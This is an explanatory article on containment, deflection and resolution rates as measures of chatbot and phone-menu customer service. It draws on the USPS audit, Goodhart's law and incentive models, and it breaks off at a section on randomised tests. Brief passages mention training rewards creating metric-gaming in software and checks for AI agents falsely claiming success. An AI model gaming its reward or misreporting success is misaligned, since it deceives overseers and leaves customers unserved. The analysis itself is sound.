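# Containment and deflection rates as measures of success in automated customer service

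## What containment, deflection and resolution rates count

Companies use containment and deflection rates to judge automated customer service. The containment rate is the share of conversations begun with a chatbot that end without a transfer to a human agent. The deflection rate is the company's estimate of the share of expected contacts with human agents that self-service prevented. Unlike these two measures, which describe how much work stays away from paid staff, the resolution rate is the share of conversations that solve the customer's problem.

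A chatbot is any automated system that converses with customers by text or voice. Older chatbots include telephone menus ("press 1 for opening hours"), while many recent ones run on large language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT. Companies often report their chatbots' success by workload, speed and savings, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did for its AI assistant in 2024. A high containment rate can mean that the chatbot solves most problems or that customers cannot work out how to reach a person.

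### The chatbot as gatekeeper

Customers usually reach a chatbot first, with human agents as backup. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, call this a gatekeeper system, in which a cheap first layer handles simple requests and passes harder ones to a more expensive expert. They built their model after interviewing executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs service desks for universities and colleges.

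In their account, solving a request usually takes more than one step. The gatekeeper works down an ordered list of possible solutions, and after each failed attempt it either tries the next one or transfers the customer. In a "warm" transfer, a human gatekeeper stays on the line long enough to pass the details to the expert. In a "cold" transfer, the customer moves to the next channel and usually has to start again. The customers Dada and colleagues surveyed preferred warm transfers even when the wait was longer, but chatbots can typically make only cold ones.

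A company pays human agents for their time, but the cost of a chatbot is mostly a fixed sum for development, after which it can take a virtually unlimited number of enquiries. The company therefore saves almost the full cost of an agent's time whenever the chatbot contains a conversation instead of transferring it. The company also controls how easily customers can reach an agent, since it decides how many attempts the chatbot makes and where the button for a human agent appears on the screen.

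### The measures and their denominators

Most of the confusion about these figures comes from what each one divides by.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations that end without a transfer | All conversations begun with the chatbot | The chatbot's own log |
| Deflection rate | Expected contacts with human agents, minus actual contacts | Expected contacts with human agents | A forecast, or a comparison group without the chatbot |
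| Resolution rate | Conversations that solve the customer's problem | All conversations, or only those the chatbot finishes alone | Customers' answers, later contacts or expert review |
| Repeat-contact rate | Customers who return about the same problem within a set number of days | All customers who made contact | Records that link one person's contacts across channels |
| First-contact resolution | Customers whose problem ends with their first contact | All customers who made a first contact | Linked records, plus evidence of a solution |
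| Handle time | Total time in conversation and on work needed to close it | Number of conversations | Time stamps |
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | Sum of the ratings | Customers who answered the survey | Survey answers |

Even containment, the simplest of these measures, has no single definition. Decagon's *Chatbot containment rate*, a glossary page from a company that sells chatbots, counts a session as contained if it ends without a transfer request. Parloa's *What is containment rate in a contact center?*, from another seller, excludes customers who abandon the conversation or complete only part of their task. If someone asks a question, gets an irrelevant answer and closes the window, Decagon counts the session as contained but Parloa does not. Parloa's measure is really a resolution rate and needs the same hard-to-get data.

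Sources also disagree about how to count planned transfers. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, a paper from IBM's chatbot business, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) define containment as the portion of conversations that do not go to a human agent "for quality reasons", so a planned transfer does not lower the rate. A book chapter from the publisher Manning counts planned transfers as successes, along with automated resolutions. It counts abandoned conversations and unplanned escalations as failures, and puts customers who never wanted the chatbot and immediately left or demanded a person in a separate category. The plain containment rate mixes these groups. 365agents, which sells voice systems, acknowledges in its help page *What is call containment rate?* that a lower rate is often correct for disputed bills or healthcare intake, because those callers need a person.

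Measuring deflection requires an estimate of how many customers would have contacted a human agent if there were no chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 250 of them reach human agents. If all 1,000 would otherwise have gone to a human agent, deflection is 75%, the same as containment. If 400 of those who stayed with the chatbot would otherwise have looked up the answer themselves or not bothered, the expected contacts were only 600 and deflection is (600 − 250) ÷ 600, or about 58%. My AskAI's *Containment vs deflection vs resolution*, a vendor's blog post, describes how contact centres came to use "containment" and "deflection" interchangeably. A company that treats the two as the same is assuming, usually without saying so, that every contained customer would otherwise have contacted a human agent.

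The repeat-contact rate depends on how many days after the first contact are counted. Smart Customer Service's *Goodhart’s Law Is Eating Your Voice AI Rollout*, a trade column by the engineer Amber Sahdev, suggests 7 to 14 days. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post by the software company CallMiner, suggests 24 or 48 hours. A 48-hour window will miss a customer who waits a week for a refund that the chatbot wrongly promised, then contacts the company again. No window captures customers who move to a competitor instead of making contact again, so a low repeat-contact rate is weaker evidence of resolution than it looks. Sahdev's version of first-contact resolution, unlike the others, also requires that the system made no critical error, such as cancelling the wrong order.

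### Why containment comes from the logs and resolution does not

When a chatbot transfers a customer, the software writes the event into a log. A company can count those entries every morning, for every conversation, without anyone reading a word. The solution to the customer's problem mostly lies outside the log. The parcel arrives or it doesn't, and the refund reaches the bank account some days later or never. CallMiner's post makes the point that it is much simpler to measure the absence of a transfer than the presence of a solution. (CallMiner sells customer-service automation and analytics, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but on this the mechanics bear it out.)

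Judging whether an automated system helped customers takes more labour than tracking its automation rate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on a live customer-support system, reports the automation rate day by day over about five weeks, with averages between 84.4% and 87.8%. To find out whether the system's responses and actions addressed what customers needed, the researchers had to bring in domain experts, who assessed 747 interactions.

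Without expert review, companies infer resolution from customers' behaviour. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, uses repeat contact, which it calls the "retrial rate", to judge whether chats solved the problem. It treats customer ratings separately, since a customer may dislike a chatbot's manner and still get the right answer. A simpler method treats silence as agreement. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, counts a session as resolved if it reaches the closing stage and the user then either confirms the resolution or lets the session time out. The resolved sessions can therefore include dissatisfied customers who reached that stage and left without responding.

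Qian and colleagues point out that developers cannot measure containment until a chatbot is live, so they rely on test-set accuracy, chiefly how well the system recognises requests on topics it covers. They also note that a chatbot can raise containment by asking clarifying questions and offering several possible topics. These extra steps may help the customer reach the answer, or they may just delay a transfer.

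### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot takes 1,000 conversations. It transfers 250 to human agents, who solve every one. Of the 750 it contains, it solves 450, and in the other 300 the customer leaves without a solution. The company then makes the transfer option harder to find, perhaps by moving the button down two menus, without improving the chatbot.

| | Transfer easy to find | Transfer harder to find |
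|---|---|---|
| Transferred, and solved by human agents | 250 | 150 |
| Contained and solved | 450 | 450 |
| Contained and not solved | 300 | 400 |
| **Containment rate** | **75%** | **85%** |
| **Customers served** | **700** | **600** |

Containment rises by ten points because 100 people who would have gotten their answer from a human agent now give up instead. The resolution rate falls from 70% to 60%.

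The company could have reached the same 85% honestly by improving the chatbot to solve 100 of the cases it used to transfer. The chatbot would then have solved 550 cases and transferred 150, and 700 customers would still have got their answer, at lower cost. A manager who sees only the containment rate cannot tell which way the company reached 85%.

An anecdote in CallMiner's post shows how bad containment can happen. The post's writer tried to cancel a subscription, and the chatbot acknowledged that the renewal date in its own system looked wrong. It then kept repeating how cancellation ought to work until the writer demanded a transfer. A less patient customer would have closed the window, and the conversation would have counted as contained.

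Average handle time also falls when more customers give up. Suppose (again inventing the figures) that a conversation the chatbot solves lasts 6 minutes, one the customer abandons lasts 3, and one that is transferred lasts 12. The average drops from 6.6 minutes before the change to 5.7 after it because more customers gave up. Sahdev's remedy is to time only the successful conversations. TechRepublic's *How IVR Analytics Fixes Call Flow Issues and Frees Up Agents* gives the more usual interpretation, that a shorter time indicates customers quickly find what they need.

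The satisfaction score may not move if the survey appears only at the end of a completed conversation, because the people who gave up never see it. If the customers whose problems were solved all answer, and rate the service 4.5 out of 5 on average, the score is 4.5 both before and after the change. Had everyone answered, with those who gave up choosing 1, it would have dropped from 3.45 to 3.10.

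Repeat contacts can raise the containment rate because it is calculated per conversation, not per customer. If a customer gives up on the chatbot twice and reaches a human agent on the third try, two of the three conversations count as contained, so the rate for that customer is 67%. If the chatbot had transferred the customer on the first try, the rate would have been zero.

### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his own wording, which is narrower than the popular version. Goodhart warned that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control what happens.

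The familiar version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper "Improving ratings", about the spread of audit in British universities. She was drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin about accountability.

Goodhart's original wording fits customer service rather well, because containment is useful only while conversations without a transfer are mostly ones that went well. At the start of the invented example, 60% of contained conversations were solved. When the company raised containment by hiding the transfer option, that share fell to 53%, and containment became weaker evidence of a solution. Goodhart described only a tendency, though, and the result depends on how the company raises containment. In the version where the chatbot improved, the share rose to 65%.

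CallMiner argues that call centres had the same problem earlier with handle time. It says managers earned bonuses for short calls, so human agents rushed customers, cut off complicated calls and avoided time-consuming research. The post offers no data for this history, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

### Telephone menus and the caller who hangs up

Containment comes from interactive voice response (IVR), the telephone menus that answer callers with recorded prompts and respond to speech or key presses. According to My AskAI, chatbot sellers later adopted the measure almost unchanged. A patent on telephone systems by Peterson and Suhm describes a stricter measure than counting the calls that nobody transferred. Their method searches the record of each call to see whether the caller completed a given task, such as a payment, in the automated system, so a caller who hangs up halfway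 doesn't count. The percentage of calls in which the task was completed is the automation rate, and multiplying it by the time a human agent would have spent on the task gives the benefit.

The motive was cost. In *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs* (2017), Fluss, a consultant, put the cost of a typical call with a human agent at $3.00 to $6.50 and that of a menu transaction at $0.03 to $0.25 a minute. Fluss also estimated that menus handled roughly 55 to 95 percent of calls in many contact centres.

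The United States Postal Service has run such a menu since 1996, and its auditors have described in unusual detail what its containment rate counted. The Postal Service overhauled the system in 2015, partly to increase containment, and set a target of 80%. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) found that the rate rose from 62% in fiscal year 2018 to 78% in the eight months to May 2021. Some of this was probably real improvement. The Postal Service had reworked the menu for package tracking, where containment rose from 48% to 72%, and the share of surveyed callers who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% to 57% between fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

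The Postal Service counted every call that it did not transfer as contained, including calls where the customer hung up before getting an answer. The auditors concluded that the rate was "overstated". The Postal Service recorded whether callers stayed on the line for a closing thank-you message, and in most contained calls the caller hung up before it. Many of those callers may have heard their tracking status and hung up satisfied. Others hung up because the menus frustrated them. The records did not distinguish between the two groups, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

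The containment rate for "general inquiries" is especially doubtful. It was 93%, the highest among the categories that the auditors singled out as effective, but the system labelled every call a general inquiry until the caller chose something more specific. A caller who hung up at the opening menu would presumably have stayed in that category and counted as a success. By contrast, calls that the system routed to specialist offices often had containment below 5%, and the auditors regarded those transfers as a good thing.

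The savings estimate has the same problem. The auditors estimated that a tracking call cost $5.91 in a human agent's time, and that containing nearly 12 million of them in fiscal year 2020 had saved close to $69 million. That estimate assumes that a human agent would otherwise have taken every contained call, at full length, though the auditors acknowledged in a footnote that the average call might be shorter if agents also took the simple ones. It also counts abandoned calls as savings, even when the caller later reached an agent and the Postal Service paid for that call anyway. The auditors found that the containment rate was overstated, yet they told the Postal Service that it was essential to maximise it. Their formal recommendation was only to report completed and abandoned calls separately, and management agreed.

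Surveys were supposed to capture the customer's view, but most customers did not answer them. About 694,000 callers completed the menu's survey in fiscal year 2020, out of more than 90 million calls, or under 0.8%. Callers received the survey after completing the menu's steps, so anyone who hung up midway could not answer it. Among those who answered, nearly four in ten said the system had not resolved their issue, and 26% were very dissatisfied. The true share of unresolved issues could be higher, because the survey missed people who gave up, or lower, because it also missed people who hung up as soon as they got their answer.

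Surveys about other services can also have low response rates. Nextgov's *IG Pushes For Better Customer Experience At Postal Service* (2017) described a separate survey about mail delivery that went to more than 5.7 million people a year. Around one percent answered, and younger people were under-represented. Averages also shift with the mix of respondents. The Postal Service stopped weighting its menu survey against its survey of callers who had spoken to human agents, who gave higher scores. That change alone would have raised its combined score for fiscal year 2020 from 60.03 to 61.90.

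Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, called containment one of the most common industry measures but found analysis of it "relatively rare" in the research literature, and mostly in work on voice systems. Their explanation was that most research chatbots have no human agents to transfer customers to, and so no containment rate to measure. The team worked at LivePerson, a chatbot company, and cited a consultant's case study in which a containment rate of just 25% was worth more than $13 million over three years to one organisation.

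## Theory: when raising containment lowers resolution

Goodhart's law describes a tendency without explaining its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their framework, a regulator has a goal but can see only a metric, so it acts on the metric. In customer service, the regulator is the company, the goal is resolution and the metric is containment. The four causes often occur together but call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples involve wind speeds, school tests and dead cobras, so the customer-service examples here are hypothetical.

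### Four ways a containment target fails

A regressional failure can occur without any bad behaviour. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest containment rate. Each version's rate reflects how many problems it solves plus some noise, such as a week of unusually easy questions or a run of customers who gave up early. The top scorer will usually have been lucky as well as good. If quality and noise vary equally and both follow a normal curve, the best estimate is that a version scoring ten points above average is only five points better at solving problems. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is mild, though, because the winner is still probably better than the average version. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with AI systems, describes it as seemingly the easiest of the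 four failures to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score for the expected noise.

Selecting for a higher metric can make the real outcome worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the metric as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal curve, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors have a power-law tail (huge errors are rare but not negligible) that is thicker than the goal's own tail, a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the top-scoring options. A containment rate cannot exceed 100%, so its error cannot have such a tail, but a chatbot version with a broken transfer button would be a similar outlier. The broken button would keep nearly everyone in the chatbot and so put that version at the top of the ranking.

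Extremal failures occur when a company pushes containment outside the range in which it used to track resolution. Suppose a chatbot handles questions about opening hours and parcel tracking, and containment and resolution rise together from 30% to 50%. The company then sets a containment target of 80%. To reach it, the chatbot has to stop transferring disputed bills and bereavement cases, where the absence of a transfer is much weaker evidence of a solution. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The company may have fitted too simple a rule to too little data, or the relationship itself may change at some point.

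In customer service, one such point is the share of requests the chatbot can solve. If it can solve 55% and containment is 75%, at least 20% of customers left without a solution from it. Dada and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which chatbots could resolve 30% to 40% of enquiries in most consumer settings. Newer chatbots may well solve more, which would raise the point but not remove it.

Causal failures come from the company's own intervention. Ordinarily, when the chatbot solves a problem, the customer has no reason to ask for a person and no transfer takes place. If the company hides the transfer option, customers stop reaching a person whether or not they have an answer, so containment no longer depends on resolution. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, and it is what the company did in the example of 1,000 conversations. They also describe metric manipulation,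 in which the company changes the number directly, as it could by relabelling ordinary transfers as planned ones.

A subtler causal failure can arise because easy questions make both containment and resolution more likely. A company might therefore send only easy questions to the chatbot, which raises both rates and leaves nobody worse off. However, the remaining month-to-month differences in containment are then mostly noise, and a team that keeps tuning the chatbot on them could do damage.

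Adversarial failures require another party with its own aims, such as a vendor. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story (possibly untrue) about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A vendor that earns a fee for every contained conversation could do the equivalent by making the chatbot pop up on every page to offer help. Most visitors would close the window, and each closed window would count as a contained conversation. Less visibly, the vendor could test a hundred scripts and keep whichever scores best on the company's metric. Customers adapt too. If word gets around that typing "cancel my account" brings a person quickly, people with billing questions will type it, and the company's records of what customers want will become less accurate.

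A company can allow for noise by discounting high scores, and it can check resolution before raising the target into an untested range. Better statistics help much less with hidden buttons and vendors' tricks, because someone is deliberately trying to change the number. The strength of that temptation depends on how much money is at stake.

### What a blocked transfer saves

Take a customer whose problem only a human agent can solve, and suppose the company blocks the transfer. Let *c* be the cost of a conversation with a human agent. The company appears to have saved *c*. With probability *r*, though, the customer comes back and reaches a human agent after all, which costs *c*. The unsolved problem also costs the company an average of *L* in future profit, through cancelled subscriptions or smaller orders. The real saving is

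*c* − *rc* − *L* = *c*(1 − *r*) − *L*

Let *c* be $6, close to the Postal Service auditors' estimate for a tracking call, and let *r* be 2/3, chosen only for easy arithmetic. The saving before lost profit is then $2, so any *L* above $2 turns it into a loss.

If *L* is zero, the saving comes entirely from people who give up. Of every three customers whose transfers the company blocks, two return and cost $6 each, the same as they would have cost the first time. The third never returns, so the company saves the $6 it would have spent on help that this customer never got. A containment report would show a saving of $18 for the three.

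*L* is probably close to zero where customers have no alternative, as with a tax office or the only water company in town. It could easily be far more than $2 where they can switch to a competitor in five minutes.

The formula rests on several assumptions. The human agent would have solved the problem the first time. The returning customer gets through to an agent once, and that conversation costs the same as the first would have. The chatbot's own conversation costs nothing extra, and *L* is an average over all blocked customers, including the ones who return. The company must also be able to turn a shorter workload into money. If it employs the same number of agents either way, blocking transfers only shortens the queue. Some of these assumptions matter a good deal:

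| Assumption | Real saving per blocked customer | With *c* = $6 and *r* = 2/3 | Becomes a loss when *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | *c*(1 − *r*) − *L* | $2 − *L* | $2 |
| The return conversation costs 50% more, because the customer is angry and starts again | *c*(1 − 1.5*r*) − *L* | −*L* | $0 |
| Only customers who never return cost the company future profit (*L* each) | (1 − *r*)(*c* − *L*) | ($6 − *L*) ÷ 3 | $6 |
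| The human agent would also have paid a $40 refund | (*c* + $40)(1 − *r*) − *L* | $15.33 − *L* | $15.33 |

Refunds make the largest difference. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that many companies organise customer service in tiers that impose "hassle costs" on dissatisfied customers who want substantial redress. First-level agents have limited authority to pay out, so customers have to escalate their claims and put up with more trouble to get more money. In an earlier version of the argument, Dukes's *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (2016), the company minimises payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints. A chatbot that cannot issue refunds would be a very cheap first tier of this kind.

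This model describes what would be profitable, but it does not establish how many companies do it on purpose. Zhu told the Star Tribune in *'Your call is important to us'* that he and Dukes had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not independently measured customer service across industries.

Even a company that would lose money by blocking transfers may do it by mistake. The manager of a contact centre sees *c* at the end of the month. The lost profit shows up later in another department's sales figures, and someone would have to trace it back to a bad conversation with a chatbot.

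Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, derive a similar condition for a chatbot backed by a human agent with a separate queue for each type of request. The company chooses how many resources to give the chatbot for each request, and more resources improve the chance of success. At the end of the period, it pays a penalty, corresponding to *L*, for every request still waiting. Their lower bound on the cost of any policy requires this penalty to be at least as large as the congestion cost of one more unresolved request. If the penalty were zero, the cheapest policy would be to spend nothing on the chatbot and let the queue grow. In this model nobody gives up, so unresolved requests stay in the queue, where the company can count them. Real customers who give up are no longer in the queue, so a company can more easily underestimate the cost of their unresolved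 problems.

### Rewards for measured and unmeasured work

A vendor, a product team or the head of a contact centre is usually responsible for meeting a containment target. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only some of a party's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest, so in some cases the employer does best by paying a flat wage.

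In their model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost that rises with effort. The employer sees a noisy signal of the result and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. To apply this to customer service, let task 1 be reducing transfers, which the employer can measure, and task 2 be making sure that difficult problems get solved, which it cannot. If the best arrangement involves some effort on both, the best bonus rate for task 1 is

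bonus = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 becomes costly. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.

Suppose the company measures transfers perfectly, so that the risk term is zero, and let *B*₁ be 6 and *B*₂ be 10. If the tasks do not compete for effort, *C*₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 6. If *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the best bonus falls to 1. If *C*₁₂ is eight-tenths of *C*₂₂, the best bonus is −2, so the company would do better to penalise the measured task, even though it is useful and perfectly measured.

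The case for a flat wage is strongest when the unmeasured task is vital. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and without these the job is worth nothing. If the owner offers any bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into that. Under a flat wage, the builder has no reason to favour one task, so is willing to divide the effort as the owner asks. The result holds even for a builder who does not mind risk. It assumes that effort moves freely between the tasks and that the builder will do some work without a bonus, which seems fair for most jobs.

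A chatbot has no effort to divert in this sense, but the people who build it do. A month that engineers spend on getting transfers down is a month that they do not spend on correcting wrong answers. (Rewards used in training can create a related problem in the software itself.)

The best bonus goes up, however, if effort on one task makes the other easier, because *C*₁₂ is then negative. For example, when engineers connect a chatbot to the refund system, it can solve more problems, so fewer customers need a transfer. A company whose engineers mostly do this kind of work can reward containment quite heavily without much harm.

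Holmstrom and Milgrom give customer goodwill as an example of an asset that a company may be unable to measure. They use it to explain Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own sales staff while others used independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a company used in-house staff was how hard it was to measure individual sales. This fits the theory, since an employee on a smaller commission has less reason to neglect goodwill, but the evidence is about sales rather than customer service.

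When measurement is poor, a company has two other tools under this theory. It can put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong rewards only for the first. For example, a chatbot could handle parcel tracking while human agents handle disputes, but a chatbot team with a containment bonus should not decide which requests go where. The company can also impose rules, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as substitutes for incentives. A rule that the chatbot must offer to transfer the customer to a person after two failed attempts would limit the damage without anyone having to measure resolution.

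### The gatekeeper model

Dada and colleagues model a profit-maximising company whose customers can choose whether to use its chatbot. They represent the chatbot by a single number, the probability that it solves a request. The development cost rises at an increasing rate with this probability. In their numerical scenarios, doubling the probability multiplies the cost by about six or by eight.

The chatbot makes every attempt its developers programmed, then passes the customer to an expert by cold transfer. The expert solves the problem but takes longer and charges more than after a warm transfer.

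Customers in the model compare the human channel, the chatbot and a fixed outside option, and pick whichever suits them best. They differ in how much they value each channel, which allows for people who dislike chatbots. They also dislike waiting. Each period in service lowers their satisfaction by one unit at first, by 1.25 units after a warm transfer and by 2 units after a cold one. The chatbot is always available, while the human agents may be busy. The company earns money only from customers who choose to come, so it loses business if the chatbot is bad.

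The company then chooses the chatbot's success probability, the number of first-level human agents and when those agents should pass a customer to an expert. Dada and colleagues calculated the best design for twelve combinations of wages and development costs. Eight designs used both human agents and a chatbot at the first level, three used only a chatbot, and one used only human agents. The best success probability was 0.83 to 0.90 when development was cheap and its cost rose slowly. In the other scenarios it never exceeded 0.59.

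They looked most closely at a scenario with medium wages, where developing a chatbot starts out cheap but quickly becomes expensive:

| Design | First-level human agents | What they do after a failed first attempt | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | Transfer the customer | 1.70 |
| Chatbot added, nothing else changed | 3 | Transfer the customer | 2.40 |
| Chatbot added, transfer policy changed | 3 | Keep trying | 2.70 |
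| Everything chosen together | 2 | Keep trying | 2.82 |

In the best design, the chatbot solves about 29% of its requests and passes on the other 71%. This takes enough work off the human agents that they can stay with each customer until they solve the problem, and the better service attracts more customers. Dada and colleagues conclude that adding a chatbot can improve service quality.

So the most profitable containment rate in this scenario is only about 29%. Raising it further would still help some customers, but the extra development would cost more than it brought in. A manager told to maximise containment would overspend on the chatbot or, in practice, hide the transfer button.

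The model leaves out the possibility that a company hides the transfer button. In the model, every customer whom the company admits eventually gets a solution and nobody gives up, so containment and chatbot resolution are equal. Customers also know each channel's performance before they choose, and the company delivers what it promised. Real customers seldom know a chatbot's success rate in advance, so a company that lets service slip will lose them more slowly than the model implies.

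In the same scenario of the model, a company can also come close to the best profit with worse service, using a chatbot and a single human agent who always transfers after a first failure. Dada and colleagues see this as flexibility to position the company as cheap or as good. But it means that profit alone would barely discourage the company from giving customers the worse service.

### When containment and resolution rise together

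However, most ways of raising containment are probably ordinary improvements. A chatbot that understands more questions, or that can look up an order and change the address, solves more problems and transfers fewer customers. It also answers immediately, even at night. Customers who need a person face a shorter queue because the chatbot handles the easy questions.

*Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) compares one human agent working alone with the same agent behind a chatbot, and proves how many times as many customers the combined system can take without longer waits. This factor is the average time the human agent needs per question, divided by the time spent on hard questions averaged over all questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy and take the agent 4 minutes, and half are hard and take 8. The average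 is 6 minutes. If the chatbot answers all the easy ones, the agent spends 8 minutes on half of the questions, or 4 minutes per question overall. The system can then take 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times as many customers without longer waits.

Oshrat and colleagues also tested it on people. Twenty recruits played a computer game about building PCs and asked a help desk when they got stuck. In one condition a human agent served 11 clients alone, and in the other a human agent with chatbots served 18. They chose these numbers to keep waits for the human agent about the same in both conditions. Each recruit was the only real client in the session, and the rest were simulated to take up the agent's time. With the chatbots, recruits got their answers about 44% faster on average and gave higher satisfaction grades. A game with twenty players is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the theorem.

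The design of the system matters more than the size of the study. The theorem assumes that the chatbot quickly recognises questions it cannot answer. In the experiments, the chatbot made only one attempt and passed the question on when in doubt. The model also lets customers keep their place in the human agent's queue while they talk to the chatbot, so a failed attempt does not lengthen their wait. A conversation ends with the chatbot only if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory. Containment is almost the same as resolution under these rules, but the theorem does not show whether customers are better off in systems without them.

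*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of voice-based AI in a call centre. The study found that the AI could reduce complaints, but that speech recognition failures increased both complaints and demand for human service.

It is also wrong to assume that every customer who asks for a person needs one. Some ask out of habit, and the chatbot would have solved their problem if they had given it a minute. Making the transfer slightly harder to find could save these customers a wait. Let *s* be the share of additional contained conversations in which the chatbot does solve the problem. Each of those saves the full *c*, and the rest save *c*(1 − *r*) − *L*, so the average saving is

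*c* − (1 − *s*)(*rc* + *L*)

With *c* at $6, *r* at 2/3 and *L* at $10, the company breaks even when *s* is about 57%. If the chatbot solves eight in ten of the extra cases, the company gains an average of $3.20 per case, even though two in ten customers don't get their problem solved by the chatbot. A company that knows its own *L* can calculate its break-even point and has good reason to leave the transfer button as it is when *s* is low.

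This reply refutes any claim that high containment is bad in itself. As chatbots improve, the possible damage also shrinks, because a chatbot that can solve 90% of requests has at most 10% left to block, though those may be the cases with the largest *L*, such as a wrongly frozen account. But the reply doesn't justify using containment as a target, because *s* does not appear in the containment rate. A team that needs five more points by the end of the quarter can get them by moving the button in an afternoon, whereas improving the chatbot can take months.

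### Adding repeat contacts or satisfaction to the target

An obvious fix is to reward a broader set of measures than containment alone, because it is harder to cheat on several at once. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work for one person over a long period, gives a formula for this. If several independent checks look for false claims of success, the share of false claims that go undetected is at most the product of the checks' chances of missing one. Two checks that each catch 60% leave at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% undetected, and a third check with the same detection rate lowers that to 6.4%.

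The formula depends on the checks being independent, and the usual checks in customer service are not. Suppose a company blocks 300 customers who needed a transfer, and 200 come back while 100 give up for good. Repeat-contact records identify the 200, and a satisfaction survey identifies 150 of the 300. If the two checks were independent, together they would miss only 50 customers (1/3 × 1/2 × 300). But if the survey goes out only after a completed conversation, all 150 are probably among the 200 who came back, in which case the checks still miss 100. Those 100 customers also account for the whole apparent saving when *L* is zero.

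Penalizing repeat contacts helps deter a team from blocking transfers that customers need. Suppose a team gains one point for each transfer avoided and loses two for each customer who returns. With *r* at 2/3, blocking a needed transfer changes the score by 1 − 4/3, a loss of a third of a point. The team can respond by solving more problems or by making it harder for customers to come back, perhaps by taking the telephone number off the website. If that cuts *r* to 1/3, blocking a needed transfer again raises the score, by a third of a point, and the apparent saving before lost profit rises from $2 to $4.

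Satisfaction scores capture something that containment misses, but they also measure things other than resolution. In the Alibaba experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, customer ratings declined in chats that the AI system finished without escalation. The researchers attributed this to the system's communication style rather than to worse problem-solving. A team with a satisfaction target could therefore raise its scores by making the chatbot warmer or handing out vouchers, without resolving more problems.

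Averaging several measures reduces ordinary noise. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the average of four measures has half the typical error of one. Averaging gives less protection against a rare, enormous error in one measure. For example, a version of the chatbot with a broken transfer button may score so high on containment that its average is still good. Minimum standards for each measure would work better here, because a high score on one could not make up for a failure on another. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using multiple metrics and restrictions follows similar dynamics to using one metric.

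Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it. A company that measures resolution only through a limited survey should therefore pay less for containment. Keeping the containment bonus and adding a small one for satisfaction leaves most of the incentive to favor containment in place.

The most useful additional check would not depend on what the customer does next. A company could have people outside the chatbot team read a random sample of contained conversations and follow up with the customers. Some customers won't respond, but a reviewer can often tell from the conversation that their problem wasn't solved. This would catch at least some of the people who never return or fill in a survey. The company would have to pay for every conversation reviewed.

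Even this leaves *L* unknown, because reading a conversation does not reveal whether the customer will still be buying in a year. A company could estimate *L* by making transfers harder for a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend over the following year.

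## Randomised tests in live customer service

In the month a company introduces a chatbot, a sale may also end, a courier may go on strike and newly hired human agents may get better at their jobs. A dashboard that compares that month with the previous one mixes these effects with the chatbot's. In a randomised test, or A/B test, the company randomly assigns customers or human agents either to the new system or to a control group without it. Both groups go through the same sale and strike, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the new system is the likely cause.

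### A dashboard compared with an experiment

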